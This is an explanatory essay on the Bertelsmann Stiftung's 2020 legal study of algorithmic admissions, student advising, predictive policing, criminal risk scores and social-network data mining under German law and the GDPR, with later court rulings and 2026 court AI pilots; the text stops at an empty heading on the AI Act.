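# "Automatisch erlaubt?": the Bertelsmann Stiftung's 2020 study of five algorithmic systems under German and EU law

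## Who may decide and by which criteria: university places and criminal courts

In January 2020 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published *Automatisch erlaubt?* ("Automatically allowed?"), a legal study by Mario Martini, Jonas Botta, David Nink and Michael Kolain. They examine whether five uses of algorithms, most of them known from abroad, would be lawful in Germany: allocating university places, advising students, predicting crime, supporting criminal judges and mining social networks for business. Their answers rest mainly on the German constitution and on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

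### University places

The study's test case for university places is France, where software has distributed most bachelor's places for years. The older French system, Admission Post Bac, ran from 2009 to 2017, according to SocInfo's *Le parcoursup du combattant* (2024). It took applicants' addresses into account, and because most of the leading universities are in Paris, pupils from the city's wealthy inner districts got ahead of pupils from the suburbs or the southern coast. Only a long lawsuit revealed the extent of the unequal treatment. The French data protection authority also objected in 2017, finding that the government had not told applicants how the algorithm worked or who could see their data.

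Parcoursup replaced the old system in 2018. This time the state published the code, but without an explanation to help laypeople. In sought-after subjects such as medicine, the universities have a say in the final choice, and they kept their own criteria secret. An administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered one university to disclose them in February 2019, but four months later the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the order.

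Germany also rations places in subjects such as medicine and pharmacy. Under a 2019 treaty between the German states, 30 percent of these places go to the applicants with the best Abitur (school-leaving) grades. Another 10 percent depend on criteria other than school grades, such as aptitude tests or interviews. The universities award the remaining 60 percent through their own procedures, which must combine the grade with other criteria. German universities use the Gale-Shapley algorithm to match applicants to places. Each programme offers its places to the applicants at the top of its ranking, and each applicant provisionally keeps the best offer and turns down the rest. The freed places go to the next applicants on the lists, and the process repeats until nothing changes.

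Martini and colleagues correctly add that Parcoursup uses the same algorithm, Gale-Shapley. Mathieu, who worked on Parcoursup, describes it as the system's base in *Algorithmes et transformation des processus des administrations* (2022), and L'Opinion's *Parcoursup, désincarnation et bataille juridique* (2022) agrees. But in Mathieu's account, the computer receives only the programmes' rankings and capacities, and applicants answer offers themselves, round by round, instead of submitting a ranked list of wishes. Neither version of Gale-Shapley contains admission criteria. Any unfairness comes from the rankings and priorities that people enter, so the legal argument has to be about those.

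"Automatisch erlaubt?" starts from the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The Federal Constitutional Court has derived a right to a share in existing university places from the freedom to choose an occupation and the principles of equality and the welfare state. This right does not entitle applicants to a place in a particular subject at a particular university, but they can demand that the state award the existing places by criteria that are objectively appropriate and reasonable to impose on an individual.

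The court holds that parliament must set these criteria, because choices that shape people's lives to this degree need a statute. Universities have some latitude within the statute, but no right to invent criteria (*Kriterienerfindungsrecht*). This restriction applies all the more to the companies that write the software.

Parliament may not choose just any criteria either. The courts have rejected quotas for a state's own residents because every German has the same civic rights in every state. Applicants' finances may not count, because they have no factual connection with access to education. This rules out even well-meant preferences, such as one for students on state grants. It is less clear whether sex may count. The Constitutional Court struck down a Berlin sex quota because it had no basis in federal law, but a federal statute could perhaps still create one.

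A learning system is software that derives its own decision criteria from data, and its appeal is that it finds predictors nobody thought of. Using data from LinkedIn or Facebook, it might identify who will do well in a degree, or which medical applicants will later agree to work in the countryside. This would amount to inventing criteria, which the universities may not do. The system could also find that people from certain addresses drop out more often, or that the children of wealthy parents succeed more often, and give weight to both without anyone noticing. The address would then serve as a proxy variable, a seemingly harmless feature that stands in for another, and the applicant would suffer indirect discrimination.

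Martini and colleagues want the state to test the whole system regularly with artificial data sets, and they consider spot checks by the admissions authority insufficient. Until such safeguards effectively exclude discrimination, they would permit only rule-based systems, which follow fixed criteria written by people. They say a learning system that met this standard would be lawful. Fully automatic allocation would also need its own statute. Article 22 of the GDPR forbids decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that software makes alone, unless a statute or the person's explicit consent permits them or a contract makes them necessary.

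The conclusion follows from the premises, but accepting it requires a lot of trust in fixed rules. Admission Post Bac used applicants' addresses because people had written them into the priorities, not because the system had found them in data. The German ban on residence criteria would have prevented this, while a ban on learning systems would not have. Fixed rules can also contain proxies, since a school grade may partly reflect what parents could pay for. But a rejected applicant can read a written rule and challenge it in court.

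That requires access to the rule, which the law of 2020 granted only in some cases. The GDPR required the authority to explain the logic of a decision in plain language, but only if no human official had a real part in the decision, and the authority did not necessarily have to hand over the algorithm. Freedom of information law went further, because program code held by an authority is official information. But the federal act gave private companies an absolute veto over the disclosure of their trade secrets, so a university that bought its selection software might be unable to publish the code. Universities usually come under the acts of the individual states, some of which protect trade secrets less strictly. Thuringia, for instance, weighed the interest in disclosure against the company's interest in secrecy, so an applicant there had a chance of seeing the algorithm.

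Some secrecy is defensible because applicants who know the rules can exploit them. For a time, choosing the right preferred town got some people into medicine faster than their grades would have. Martini and colleagues therefore accept limits to disclosure, but not a system that even its programmers can no longer follow.

### Risk scores in the criminal courts

Criminal courts raise a second problem, because there a judge still decides and the software only advises. The best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which courts in several US states use. It uses police data, the person's criminal record and their answers to a long questionnaire about childhood, schooling, work, family, friends, neighbourhood, finances, moral views, experience of violence, and drugs and alcohol. It produces a score from 1 to 10 for the likelihood that the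 person will reoffend. Judges consult the score when deciding on pre-trial detention, sentence length and early release.

A German judge could not use much of that questionnaire. Martini and colleagues argue that a defendant's shortage of money and their parents' convictions or divorce must not count, because German sentencing rests on personal guilt. They also argue that a decision on probation cannot rest on correlations outside the defendant's control. The point about money is weaker than the other two. The criminal code's provision on sentencing, which they cite a few pages later, lists the offender's economic circumstances among the things a judge weighs, but not a parent's conviction.

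A score based on an interview that a police or probation officer held before the hearing is also hard to reconcile with German criminal procedure. The judgment may draw only on what came up in the hearing, and the judge has to form a first-hand impression of the defendant.

German law would treat the three American uses differently. Sentencing is based on guilt for a past act, which no metric captures, and for that reason alone COMPAS as it stands would be unlawful in Germany. Decisions on detention and early release already involve forecasts, so software could help with parts of them, for example by listing the factors for and against a risk of flight. The judge would still have to decide whether there is strong suspicion and whether detention is proportionate.

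A score must not bind the judge in law, because a statute that forced judges to adopt a machine's proposal would violate judicial independence. Judges must still accept some technical changes. The Federal Court of Justice has held, for example, that a judge cannot insist on paper printouts once the commercial register is electronic. But a court administration may not oblige judges to write their reasons using only the text blocks that the software supplies.

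Nor may the score bind the judge in fact, and this is much harder to secure. People tend to rely too heavily on what a machine suggests, a tendency known as automation bias, and experiments have found it in work on legal cases as well. Martini and colleagues add what they call a Pontius Pilate effect: a judge who follows the score can wash their hands of the result. Their remedies are these:

- The judge must know the system's error rates, its criteria and what it leaves out.
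- The system should give reasons for its proposal, state how certain it is and point to gaps in its data.
- In sensitive cases the judge may also have to give reasons for adopting the proposal, in particular whether the software missed something about the individual.
- A public authority should test and approve the system before any court uses it, as Germany's national metrology institute does with speed cameras.
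- The defence must be able to check and challenge the result, as it can with a blood alcohol test.

Makers of software for the courts cannot expect to keep its essential workings from the defendant as trade secrets, although the state may withhold details that would let people manipulate their answers.

These requirements are demanding, and they conflict with the purpose of the tool. Judges save time only if they rely on the software to some extent, as Martini and colleagues concede. The more thoroughly a judge re-examines each score, the less time the software saves. No one can directly observe whether a judge was bound "in fact". A court could at least record how often its judges depart from the score. If they never do, the duty to give reasons has probably become a formality.

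### Two ways of being fair

A further difficulty is that a score can have several error rates, which may support different conclusions, as in the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016, journalists at the American newsroom ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. The maker replied that its score met a valid standard of fairness and was independent of ethnicity.

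An invented example, with numbers that do not come from COMPAS, shows how both sides can be right. There are two groups of 1,000 people. In group A 50 percent reoffend, and in group B 20 percent. In both groups, the score flags 60 percent of those who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
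| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, which is the kind of fairness the maker had in mind. Yet a person who will stay out of trouble is four times as likely to get a flag in group A, which is the kind of harm ProPublica had in mind. No bias in the program is needed to produce the gap. Write p for the share of the group that reoffends, c for the share of reoffenders the score flags, and v for the share of flagged people who reoffend. The rate of wrongful flags is then

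p / (1 − p) × c × (1 − v) / v

Because c and v are the same in both groups, the difference in p alone raises the result from 10 to 40 percent. To bring group A down to 10 percent without changing what a flag means, the score would have to flag only 15 percent of group A's reoffenders, or 75 people out of 500. It would rate the other 425 as low risk.

Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters. Martini and colleagues note that the standards conflict and that the choice depends on perspective, but they do not say which standard German law requires. By their reasoning on university places, parliament ought to decide, since a choice between two kinds of error that can mean months in detention is surely no less essential than the weight of an interview in medical admissions. They also mention that COMPAS hardly did better than randomly chosen laypeople who had less information, which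 makes the trouble look less worthwhile.

### Whether the judge has to be human

All of this assumes that a human judge makes the final decision. Martini and colleagues go further and hold that a machine can never do so, even if the law is changed. One of their two arguments has held up much better than the other.

One is the text of the Basic Law, which was plainly written with human judges in mind. It entrusts judicial power to judges, guarantees everyone their lawful judge and a hearing, and refers to a judge's will, lifetime appointment and retirement. The other is what software could not do in 2020: understand language in context, handle cases far from its training examples, apply common sense or develop a legal argument of its own. The programs on the German market searched case law, sorted documents and compared contracts.

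The argument that software lacks the ability to judge cases no longer holds in that form. In Tech Europe's *One third fewer judges*, the judge Guise-Rübe rates ChatGPT's solutions to legal cases at the level of an upper-average student or trainee lawyer, and expects that Germany could need a third fewer judges by 2035. This is one judge's estimate, and a trainee lawyer is less qualified than a presiding judge. But a system that writes passable solutions to legal cases is doing what the 2020 analysis considered out of reach "for the foreseeable future". German courts are also piloting software that drafts judgments. The remaining technical complaints are about reliability, since language models still invent facts and nobody can fully trace how they reach an answer.

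The text still stands, and the judiciary now relies on it. The *Grundlagenpapier 2026* by the presidents of Germany's higher courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026) insists that every case must remain open to review by a human who gives individual reasons. It derives this requirement from the right to a lawful judge, the right to a hearing and human dignity, none of which depends on how good the models are.

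In part of the older textual argument, Martini and colleagues read "lawful judge" as a person because only a person has the empathy to understand what a judgment does to someone's life. If software came to predict those consequences well, that reading would need another justification, most likely that a defendant is entitled to a decision from someone who can be held responsible for it.

"Never" is still too strong, because Parliament can amend most of the Basic Law with a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The exception is a core of principles, including human dignity, that cannot be amended. Such a majority could therefore allow a machine to replace the human judge, unless the requirement of a human judge belongs to that core. Martini and colleagues mention the core but don't examine whether it includes this requirement, since they thought the technical limits had already settled the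 question.

### What German courts use in 2026

For now, the courts use AI well below that level. Baden-Württemberg's civil courts remove personal data from judgments with JANO, a program that went live in December 2025. The federal government told the Bundestag that JANO and a similar project already find more of the relevant passages than staff do by hand. Bavaria has rolled out Codefy, which structures case files, across the state. In August 2026 the Ministerium der Justiz und für Digitalisierung Brandenburg announced another AI research tool for its staff (*Brandenburg treibt Digitalisierung der Justiz konsequent voran*, 2026).

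The tools closest to judging are for mass litigation. At the higher regional courts in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, an assistant named OLGA helps with the thousands of claims over manipulated diesel engines. According to Spoenle's *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called 'Dieselgate' scandal* (2026), it helps judges classify the cases and relieves them of repetitive work. MAKI, a project led by Lower Saxony and still in development and testing, summarises files and sets the parties' submissions side by side. The local court in Erding is piloting a system that extracts the data from an air passenger's claim and drafts the judgment. State justice ministers support this direction, and the Justizministerkonferenz's *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (2026) stresses the value of AI for ordering files and arguments in mass proceedings.

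The Erding pilot is close to the "red line" drawn by the Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte. They draw it where AI stops assisting and starts to prejudge the weighing of evidence, the application of norms to facts, the exercise of discretion, or forecasts with direct legal effect. They urge caution with AI-drafted decisions, because a draft can anchor a judge who remains formally free to decide otherwise. They also point out that automation bias grows where people routinely make many similar decisions. Mass litigation fits that description closely, so the courts are introducing these tools where judges are most likely to accept the results without checking them.

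In the criminal courts, the same paper finds no specific use of AI yet, although investigators already use it in cybercrime and economic crime cases. A German version of COMPAS would be harder to introduce in 2026 than in 2020. Martini and colleagues allowed for software that helps to forecast flight or reoffending, provided the judge remained free to disagree. The presidents' red line would rule out a forecast that in practice determines whether someone stays in custody.

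## Which data may be used: student advice, police forecasts and social networks

A system with lawful criteria still needs a legal ground for processing personal data, either the consent of the person concerned or a law that permits the use. Even then, purpose limitation restricts how data collected for one purpose may be used for another. The lawfulness of the other three systems that Martini and colleagues examined depends mainly on these rules.

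### Student advice

Almost one in three students who start a bachelor's degree in Germany drops out, and in the natural sciences the figure is close to 40 percent. Only 48 percent of dropouts manage to organise their studies on their own, compared with 81 percent of graduates. University advisers often consider their services badly under-resourced, so software that guides each student individually is appealing. The best-known example is eAdvisor at Arizona State University. It helps new students choose a main subject and then recommends courses until they graduate, based on their own record and the experience of former students. It sends students who fall behind to a human adviser and blocks them from choosing further courses if they ignore its advice.

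Besides grades, programs of this kind use campus police records, dormitory records and information about students' finances. A merit scholarship counts as a good sign, while a job unrelated to the degree tends to count against the student. Some programs also measure attendance through log-ins to the campus Wi-Fi. Martini and colleagues add that one university analyses, for research only, how students use its CatCard, which opens buildings and pays for lunch. They name Arizona State, but the CatCard belongs to the University of Arizona in Tucson.

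The programs supposedly predict a student's success with up to 90 percent certainty. That is less impressive where about two thirds of students graduate, as in Germany, because a program that predicted success for everybody would already be right about 67 percent of the time. Even a correct forecast can only help keep a student at university if somebody acts on it.

Whether a German university may use such software depends on the law of its state. Most state laws list advice among the duties of professors, which does not stop a university from offering software as well. The exceptions are Berlin and Brandenburg, whose laws specify that professors give advice on a student's subject (in Berlin with the help of at least one student assistant). Martini and colleagues read this as excluding everyone else. They doubt that the other states had software in mind when they left the question open.

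Finding a legal ground for using the data is harder. The university could ask students for consent, which must be informed, specific to a purpose and freely given. But students may not feel able to refuse, because the university controls their access to courses and exams. For this reason, the GDPR treats consent given to a public authority as involuntary in case of doubt. The university can remove the doubt by making the program optional and not disadvantaging students who refuse. Even then, students can withdraw their consent at any time, and the program is most efficient when it covers everyone.

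A statute is therefore the more reliable legal basis. The GDPR lets universities process the data they need for a public task if national law provides for it, and some state university laws mention student advice expressly. Students can then object only for reasons arising from their particular situation, such as security concerns after a cyberattack on the university. For sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, the GDPR also requires that processing based on a statute serve a "substantial public interest". Martini and colleagues do not think student advice does, so a program that counts how often a student was ill on exam days would need the student's express consent.

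Purpose limitation rules out most of the American data sources. A student tells the grants office about their finances to get a grant, and gives the dormitory personal details to get a room. Predicting exam results is a different purpose, so the university would need consent or a specific statute to reuse the data for it. The GDPR sets looser rules for scientific research, but student advice counts as teaching. The university must also anonymise former students' records before using them for comparison.

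These limits leave a program that works mainly with current students' course and exam records and supports a human adviser. Martini and colleagues consider such a program lawful, but they do not estimate how much less accurate it would be. Enforcement is also weak, because data protection authorities cannot fine a public university that exceeds the limits, although its students can sue for damages.

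### Police forecasts

When the study appeared, German police used forecasting software mainly for burglaries, and it worked without data about individuals. The method relies on "near repeats", the pattern that after a professional burglary, another one nearby becomes more likely for a while. Programs such as PRECOBS in Bavaria and SKALA in North Rhine-Westphalia analyse past offences and mark areas where the risk is well above normal. Useful details include the time, place, stolen goods and burglar's method. SKALA adds data on purchasing power and the make-up of the population, but leaves out victims' names and addresses because they would not improve the forecast.

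Data protection law covers only personal data, so Martini and colleagues place these programs outside it and find them lawful. This holds only if the forecast areas are large enough. A forecast for a single house is in effect a forecast about the people who live there, and the German police have deliberately avoided such precision. A forecast also gives officers no new powers. A mark on the map does not legally amount to a danger or a suspicion, so an officer needs other grounds to send someone away from a marked street. A feedback loop is still a risk, because extra patrols in a poor district may record more offences there, which then raise the next forecast.

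The evidence that the forecasts work is mixed. Bavaria's interior ministry reported almost 9 percent fewer burglaries for 2015 and credited this partly to PRECOBS, but also to targeted checks and investigations across state borders. The software's own effect can't be determined from that figure. Researchers at a Max Planck Institute found a moderate effect at best in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart. Burglary rates also fluctuate by chance, and burglars can move to streets where the police patrol less.

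Chicago went much further with its Strategic Subject List. From 2013 an algorithm calculated a daily score between 1 and 500 for everyone the police had ever taken into custody or fingerprinted, almost 400,000 people and more than a seventh of the population. A high score meant a high risk of involvement in a shooting or other violent crime, as offender or victim, and the police could then put the person under special surveillance or visit them at home. "Automatisch erlaubt?" describes the list as still in use, but Chicago's police had dropped it in November 2019, two months before the study was published.

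Martini and colleagues cite a New York Times analysis as evidence against the list. It found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores were involved in less than 20 percent of the city's gun crimes in 2016. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because those 1,400 people made up only 0.35 percent of the list. If their share of gun crime was anywhere near 20 percent, the score did find people at unusually high risk. For the law, it matters more how many of the 1,400 had nothing to do with any shooting, which the figure does not show. The study also cites stronger evidence, an evaluation by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood in which the pilot project did not appear to reduce gun violence. In Switzerland, DyRiAS, a program that assesses how dangerous individuals are, wrongly flagged two out of three.

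German law does not forbid risk lists as such. The state has a duty to protect life, and the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) already uses a program called Radar-iTE to assess Islamist terrorism suspects. But such lists fall under the Law Enforcement Directive, which applies instead of the GDPR in policing and criminal justice. They also interfere with informational self-determination, the constitutional right to decide in principle who may use one's personal data and for what. That interference must be necessary and proportionate to the crime the list is meant to prevent.

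Martini and colleagues think a list like Chicago's would fail this test. The police do not need the personal data as long as nobody can show that those data produce the useful results. The list also covers people who gave the police no reason to record them, possibly including some with no police history. Preventing murder can justify a deeper intrusion than preventing shoplifting, but not permanent scores for a seventh of a city. Forecasts about individuals would be lawful only for serious crimes and under a sufficiently precise statute. In 2020 no German state's police law contained such a provision, not even in Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia, which had recently allowed their police to intervene earlier.

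### The 2023 judgment and the police platforms of 2026

In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) ruled on a broader kind of police software. Hesse and Hamburg had allowed their police to link separate databases and search them together. Hesse's police did this thousands of times a year on the hessenDATA platform, while Hamburg's had not yet begun. The court found both powers unconstitutional (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023).

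The court starts from purpose limitation. The police may reuse data as a lead if the same authority is working on the same task to protect the same legal interest. They may reuse it for a new purpose if, roughly, they could lawfully collect it again for that purpose. These rules are not enough when software analyses the data, because the analysis creates new knowledge. By combining records about a person and their contacts, it can come close to a full personality profile. The court therefore set further conditions, which become stricter as a law allows more data and more powerful methods.

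| What the law allows | What must be at stake | What the police must show |
|---|---|---|
| Serious intrusion, such as broad analysis that can produce personal profiles | Life, limb, liberty or something of similar weight | An identifiable danger |
| Less serious intrusion | Interests of considerable weight | An identifiable danger |
| Less serious intrusion | Particularly weighty interests | Possibly less than an identifiable danger |
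| Only what officers could realistically find by hand, or only dangerous places | No extra condition | Compliance with purpose limitation may be enough |

An identifiable danger (*konkretisierte Gefahr*) means that facts already point to a particular kind of event and to particular people, even if the harm is not imminent. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg limited neither the data nor the methods, so the strictest standard applied, and neither law met it. Hesse's police explained that they ran an analysis only after an offence or a suspected offence, and only if they expected similar ones, but the court did not accept this as a substitute. The court judged the laws by what their wording permitted, including self-learning systems and forecasts of how dangerous a person is, even though unlimited analysis was not yet technically possible.

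A German version of Chicago's list would be very unlikely to meet the requirements of this judgment. The police would need facts pointing to a danger before they ran the analysis, whereas the list scored hundreds of thousands of people to find the danger. The judgment is favourable to burglary maps, but on different grounds from the study's. Martini and colleagues consider such maps lawful because they use no personal data. The court's lighter standard depends on the tool's output, so it could also cover a tool that processes some personal data but identifies only places.

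Police platforms continued to spread after the judgment, which voided Hamburg's power but let Hesse continue under restrictions until the end of September 2023 at the latest. Hesse amended its law that June, and the criminal law scholar Tobias Singelnstein is representing complainants against the new version (Singelnstein, *Verfassungsbeschwerdeschrift HSOG*). By September 2026 the federal and state legislatures had responded to the judgment in many different ways, and two of the new laws faced constitutional complaints, according to Bäuerle (2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*). Police in several states were using automated analysis, and draft laws would extend it to the BKA and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026, *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*) objects that the drafts leave open how to prevent discrimination, keep humans in control and give people an effective legal remedy.

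Much of the criticism concerns the amount of data. The court had shown legislatures in detail how to make an analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which databases to include. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of this guidance. The platforms merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before anyone runs a search. Botta (2026), who co-wrote the 2020 study, considers this merging a serious interference in itself. *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* argues that the laws are unconstitutional because they set neither time limits nor thresholds for storage. If the court agrees, the laws will have to limit what data enters the pool and how long it stays there, even if they set stricter conditions for each search.

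Singelnstein and Dankenbring (2026) argue in *Palantir als Türöffner für die Dystopie* that Gotham, the police software of the American company Palantir, prepares the way for risk forecasts and extends police control to ever earlier stages, before any concrete danger exists. This is a prediction about future use, but the court's method supports taking it seriously, because a power must be constitutional in every use its wording permits.

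### Social networks

In 2018 it emerged that the British firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality test that only 270,000 people had taken, because the test app also collected data about their friends. Martini and colleagues ask whether, in a more ordinary case, a bank or an insurer may use social network data to tailor an offer to a customer. The company can get the data from the network or search for them itself.

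A social network usually may not pass its users' data to third parties. Its contract with the user provides access to a platform in return for personalised advertising, and fulfilling that contract does not require sharing the data. The network's agreements with its business partners are irrelevant. Sharing can be allowed if the service itself includes offers from third parties, such as job advertisements. Otherwise the network needs consent, which the user must be able to recognise as such, so a clause hidden in the terms of use is not enough.

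A company that searches social networks itself can rely on its "legitimate interests", including commercial ones. The GDPR permits the processing unless the user's interests outweigh the company's, and Martini and colleagues conclude that the company may therefore proceed when the two weigh equally. They give great weight to an exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". If a company may use even health data once the patient has published them, they argue, it may certainly use less sensitive information. They treat a post as public if anyone can in fact open it, whether or not the user meant it for everyone. A travel company could therefore use a customer's public complaint about a hotel's Turkish bath to learn what kind of holiday the customer likes.

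The exception does not cover a nude photo that a former partner uploads, or people who appear in someone else's picture of a food bank queue. An accident insurer may not charge a customer more because of paragliding photos they shared only with friends. A home insurer's employee may not join a closed barbecue group under a false name to find out who grills on the balcony. Companies also may not combine public sources into a comprehensive personality profile. When they do use public data, they generally have to tell the person where it came from, unless this would take disproportionate effort. People still have the right to ask a company which of their data it has processed, but in practice they will ask only if they already suspect something.

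The EU Court of Justice has since taken a stricter view in *Case C-252/21*, decided in July 2023 in a dispute between Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Germany's competition authority. On contracts, the court went further than the study in the same direction. A network can rely on its contract only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" for an integral part of the service, according to Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 96*. The law firm Harneys reports that the court doubted whether even personalised content met the conditions for processing without consent. The court also did not accept personalised advertising as an interest that justifies such processing, which is hard to reconcile with the study's view that commercial interests take precedence in principle. Chambers notes that the company has to prove its processing is lawful, which makes it harder for the company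 to win a close case.

On public data, the court requires an explicit choice by the user, for example through a share button with the right settings. A post visible to everyone only because the user never changed a default setting would pass the study's test but probably not the court's. The argument from sensitive to ordinary data is also weaker than it seems, because the exception lifts only the special ban on sensitive data. The company still needs one of the normal legal grounds, as Martini and colleagues concede in a footnote.

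A second ruling, from October 2024, concerned the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems, who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation, gathered outside the platform, for personalised advertising. It also held that a network may not use all the data it has for advertising without limits on time or type of data. The ruling supports the study's ban on comprehensive profiles, but it narrows what a company can infer from a single public remark. It also casts doubt on the claim in the chapter on student advice that a university may reuse a public Facebook post but not its own dormitory records. Both rulings concern Meta's own use of data, so it is still unsettled whether a bank may read a customer's public posts.

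One of several reforms that Martini and colleagues discuss would oblige networks to offer a paid version without advertising or data collection. They doubt that many people would pay and fear that privacy could become a privilege of the better-off, so they would want lower prices for minors and people on low incomes. They reject the view that the GDPR already requires such an alternative. The 2023 ruling came close to requiring one. It held that users who refuse data processing that the service does not need must be able to get an equivalent version, if necessary for an appropriate fee. Meta introduced a paid subscription without advertising in the EU a few months later.

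"Automatisch erlaubt?" is sceptical about paying users a share of what their data earn. A Facebook profile in Europe was worth roughly 50 euros a year, and such payments would encourage people to treat their privacy as something to sell. The study instead recommends taxing data traders more heavily and making companies disclose their data deals. It also recommends letting users see the profiles and predictions that networks make about them.

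Their last proposal is to let users contact people on other networks, just as they can phone someone who has a different mobile provider. It is meant to help people who stay with a network they distrust because their friends are there. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 introduced a similar duty for the largest messaging services, but not for social networks.

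## Software that only advises: the gap the study found and how EU law has treated it

Martini and colleagues end their summary by calling on the EU to close a gap in the GDPR soon. They argue that the regulation sets narrow limits for procedures that run without any human involvement but lacks sufficiently clear rules for decision support, where software prepares or recommends a decision and a person makes it. They consider this area very important in practice. Germany could hardly close the gap alone, because the GDPR is meant to harmonise data protection law almost completely and leaves member states little room to regulate algorithms. In the preface, Carla Hustedt and Ralph Müller-Eiselt of the Bertelsmann Stiftung add that the interplay of machine and human decisions causes legal difficulty in almost all five cases.

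### A blocked student

If the advising program eAdvisor rates a student as "off track" and locks them out of course registration until they have seen an adviser, Article 22 forbids this in principle because the software has decided alone. A statute or the student's explicit consent could permit it, but the student could then state their case, ask for a human to step in and demand a new assessment. The university would also have to explain the logic of the decision.

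If the program produces the same result from the same data but only alerts an adviser, who then blocks the student, Article 22 no longer applies. The duty to explain the logic also ends, as it does in admissions. Martini and colleagues say openly that universities can avoid Article 22 by using such programs only to assist staff. The student is still blocked but has fewer rights, even if the adviser looked at the alert for only a few seconds.

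German universities are close to this situation. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has developed an advising program similar to the American ones. Some state laws let universities make subject advice compulsory, and in 2020 a university in Berlin, Brandenburg or Hamburg could in extreme cases expel a student who missed the appointment. A block can also violate the student's constitutional freedom to choose an occupation, which a human adviser at a state university must respect too.

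### How wide the gap was in 2020

In *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?*, written for the foundation, Dreyer and Schulz (2018) had already described the narrow reach of Article 22. Their main worry was that the GDPR mostly gives rights to individuals, while decision software can also harm groups or society as a whole. A student cannot tell from their own file, or from an explanation of their own case, whether the program flags students with jobs far more often than others. Dreyer and Schulz therefore looked to impact assessments and to rules outside data protection law. Extending Article 22 to decision support is the obvious way to close the gap, but it would leave most of the problem they described unsolved.

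One can also argue that existing law was enough and that authorities only had to apply it. The EU's data protection authorities stated in 2018 guidelines that token human involvement does not take a decision out of Article 22, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result. Martini and colleagues accept this in substance. Having an adviser approve every alert was therefore never a way around the rule. The GDPR's other duties, such as purpose limitation and accuracy, also apply to decision support, and German administrative law generally obliges authorities to hear people before deciding against them and to give reasons for the decision.

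This is convincing for an adviser who rubber-stamps alerts, but less so for one who thinks about the student and still gives the alert too much weight. The second adviser can give reasons, but can't explain the most important one without knowing how the program produced the alert. An outside authority would also struggle to establish how carefully advisers read their alerts.

The claim about harmonisation is too broad. Four of the five uses are by the state, and the GDPR lets member states regulate data processing for public tasks in some detail. The Law Enforcement Directive, which covers the police and criminal courts, limits its rule on automated decisions in the same way as Article 22 but expressly allows stricter national safeguards. EU law did not prevent a German parliament from requiring universities or courts to explain what their software had contributed. The claim is much stronger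 for private companies, and the first important ruling concerned one of them.

### What the Court of Justice has closed

SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit agency. It calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA about her data and received her score and a general outline of the method. SCHUFA kept the details and their weighting secret and argued that only its customers made decisions. The bank did not know how the score had been calculated, so neither SCHUFA nor the bank could be made to explain it.

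The EU Court of Justice rejected this division of labour in December 2023 (Case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22 and leave people without protection.

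Under the ruling, an alert about the student could count as the decision if advisers follow it nearly every time. The ruling may not apply, however, because the case was about contracts and a score that passes from one company to another, whereas a university runs the program and employs the adviser itself. The court's concern about circumvention applies equally to a university, but its concern that the bank cannot explain the score applies only if the university bought a program it does not understand. A court would probably still extend the ruling, since otherwise an institution could avoid Article 22 by keeping both steps in-house.

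It is harder to say what counts as "strongly", because the court did not set a threshold. The obvious evidence would be a university's records of how often advisers overrule the program, but these can mislead. Advisers may agree with 95 percent of alerts because they have stopped thinking about them, or because the program flags only students who have plainly failed their compulsory courses.

A second ruling, in February 2025, settled what kind of explanation a company owes (Case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. Saying how far different data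 would have changed the result may be enough. A blocked student could learn, for example, that the program would not have flagged them if they had passed a particular exam.

A company can no longer withhold information simply by claiming that it is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. For software that comes under Article 22, applicants are therefore better off than under the German freedom of information act, which gave companies a veto.

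The gap remains when an adviser treats the alert as one indication among several and often disagrees with it. The student then has no right under these rulings to an explanation of the program's logic, although the alert may have changed the decision. Article 22 also does not cover advice without serious effects, such as an email that recommends an easier course.

Binns and Veale (2021) point out in *Is that your final decision?* that a system can be fully automatic for some people even if humans review the cases of others. An adviser sees the students whom eAdvisor flags, but nobody looks at the ones it misses. The decision that those students need no help is fully automated, though a court might not regard missing a conversation as a serious enough effect. The problem is clearer in admissions. According to Martini and colleagues, an automated first step already narrowed the pool of applicants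 in Germany's central procedure in 2020, and human review of the remaining applicants does not help those eliminated at that step.

### The AI Act

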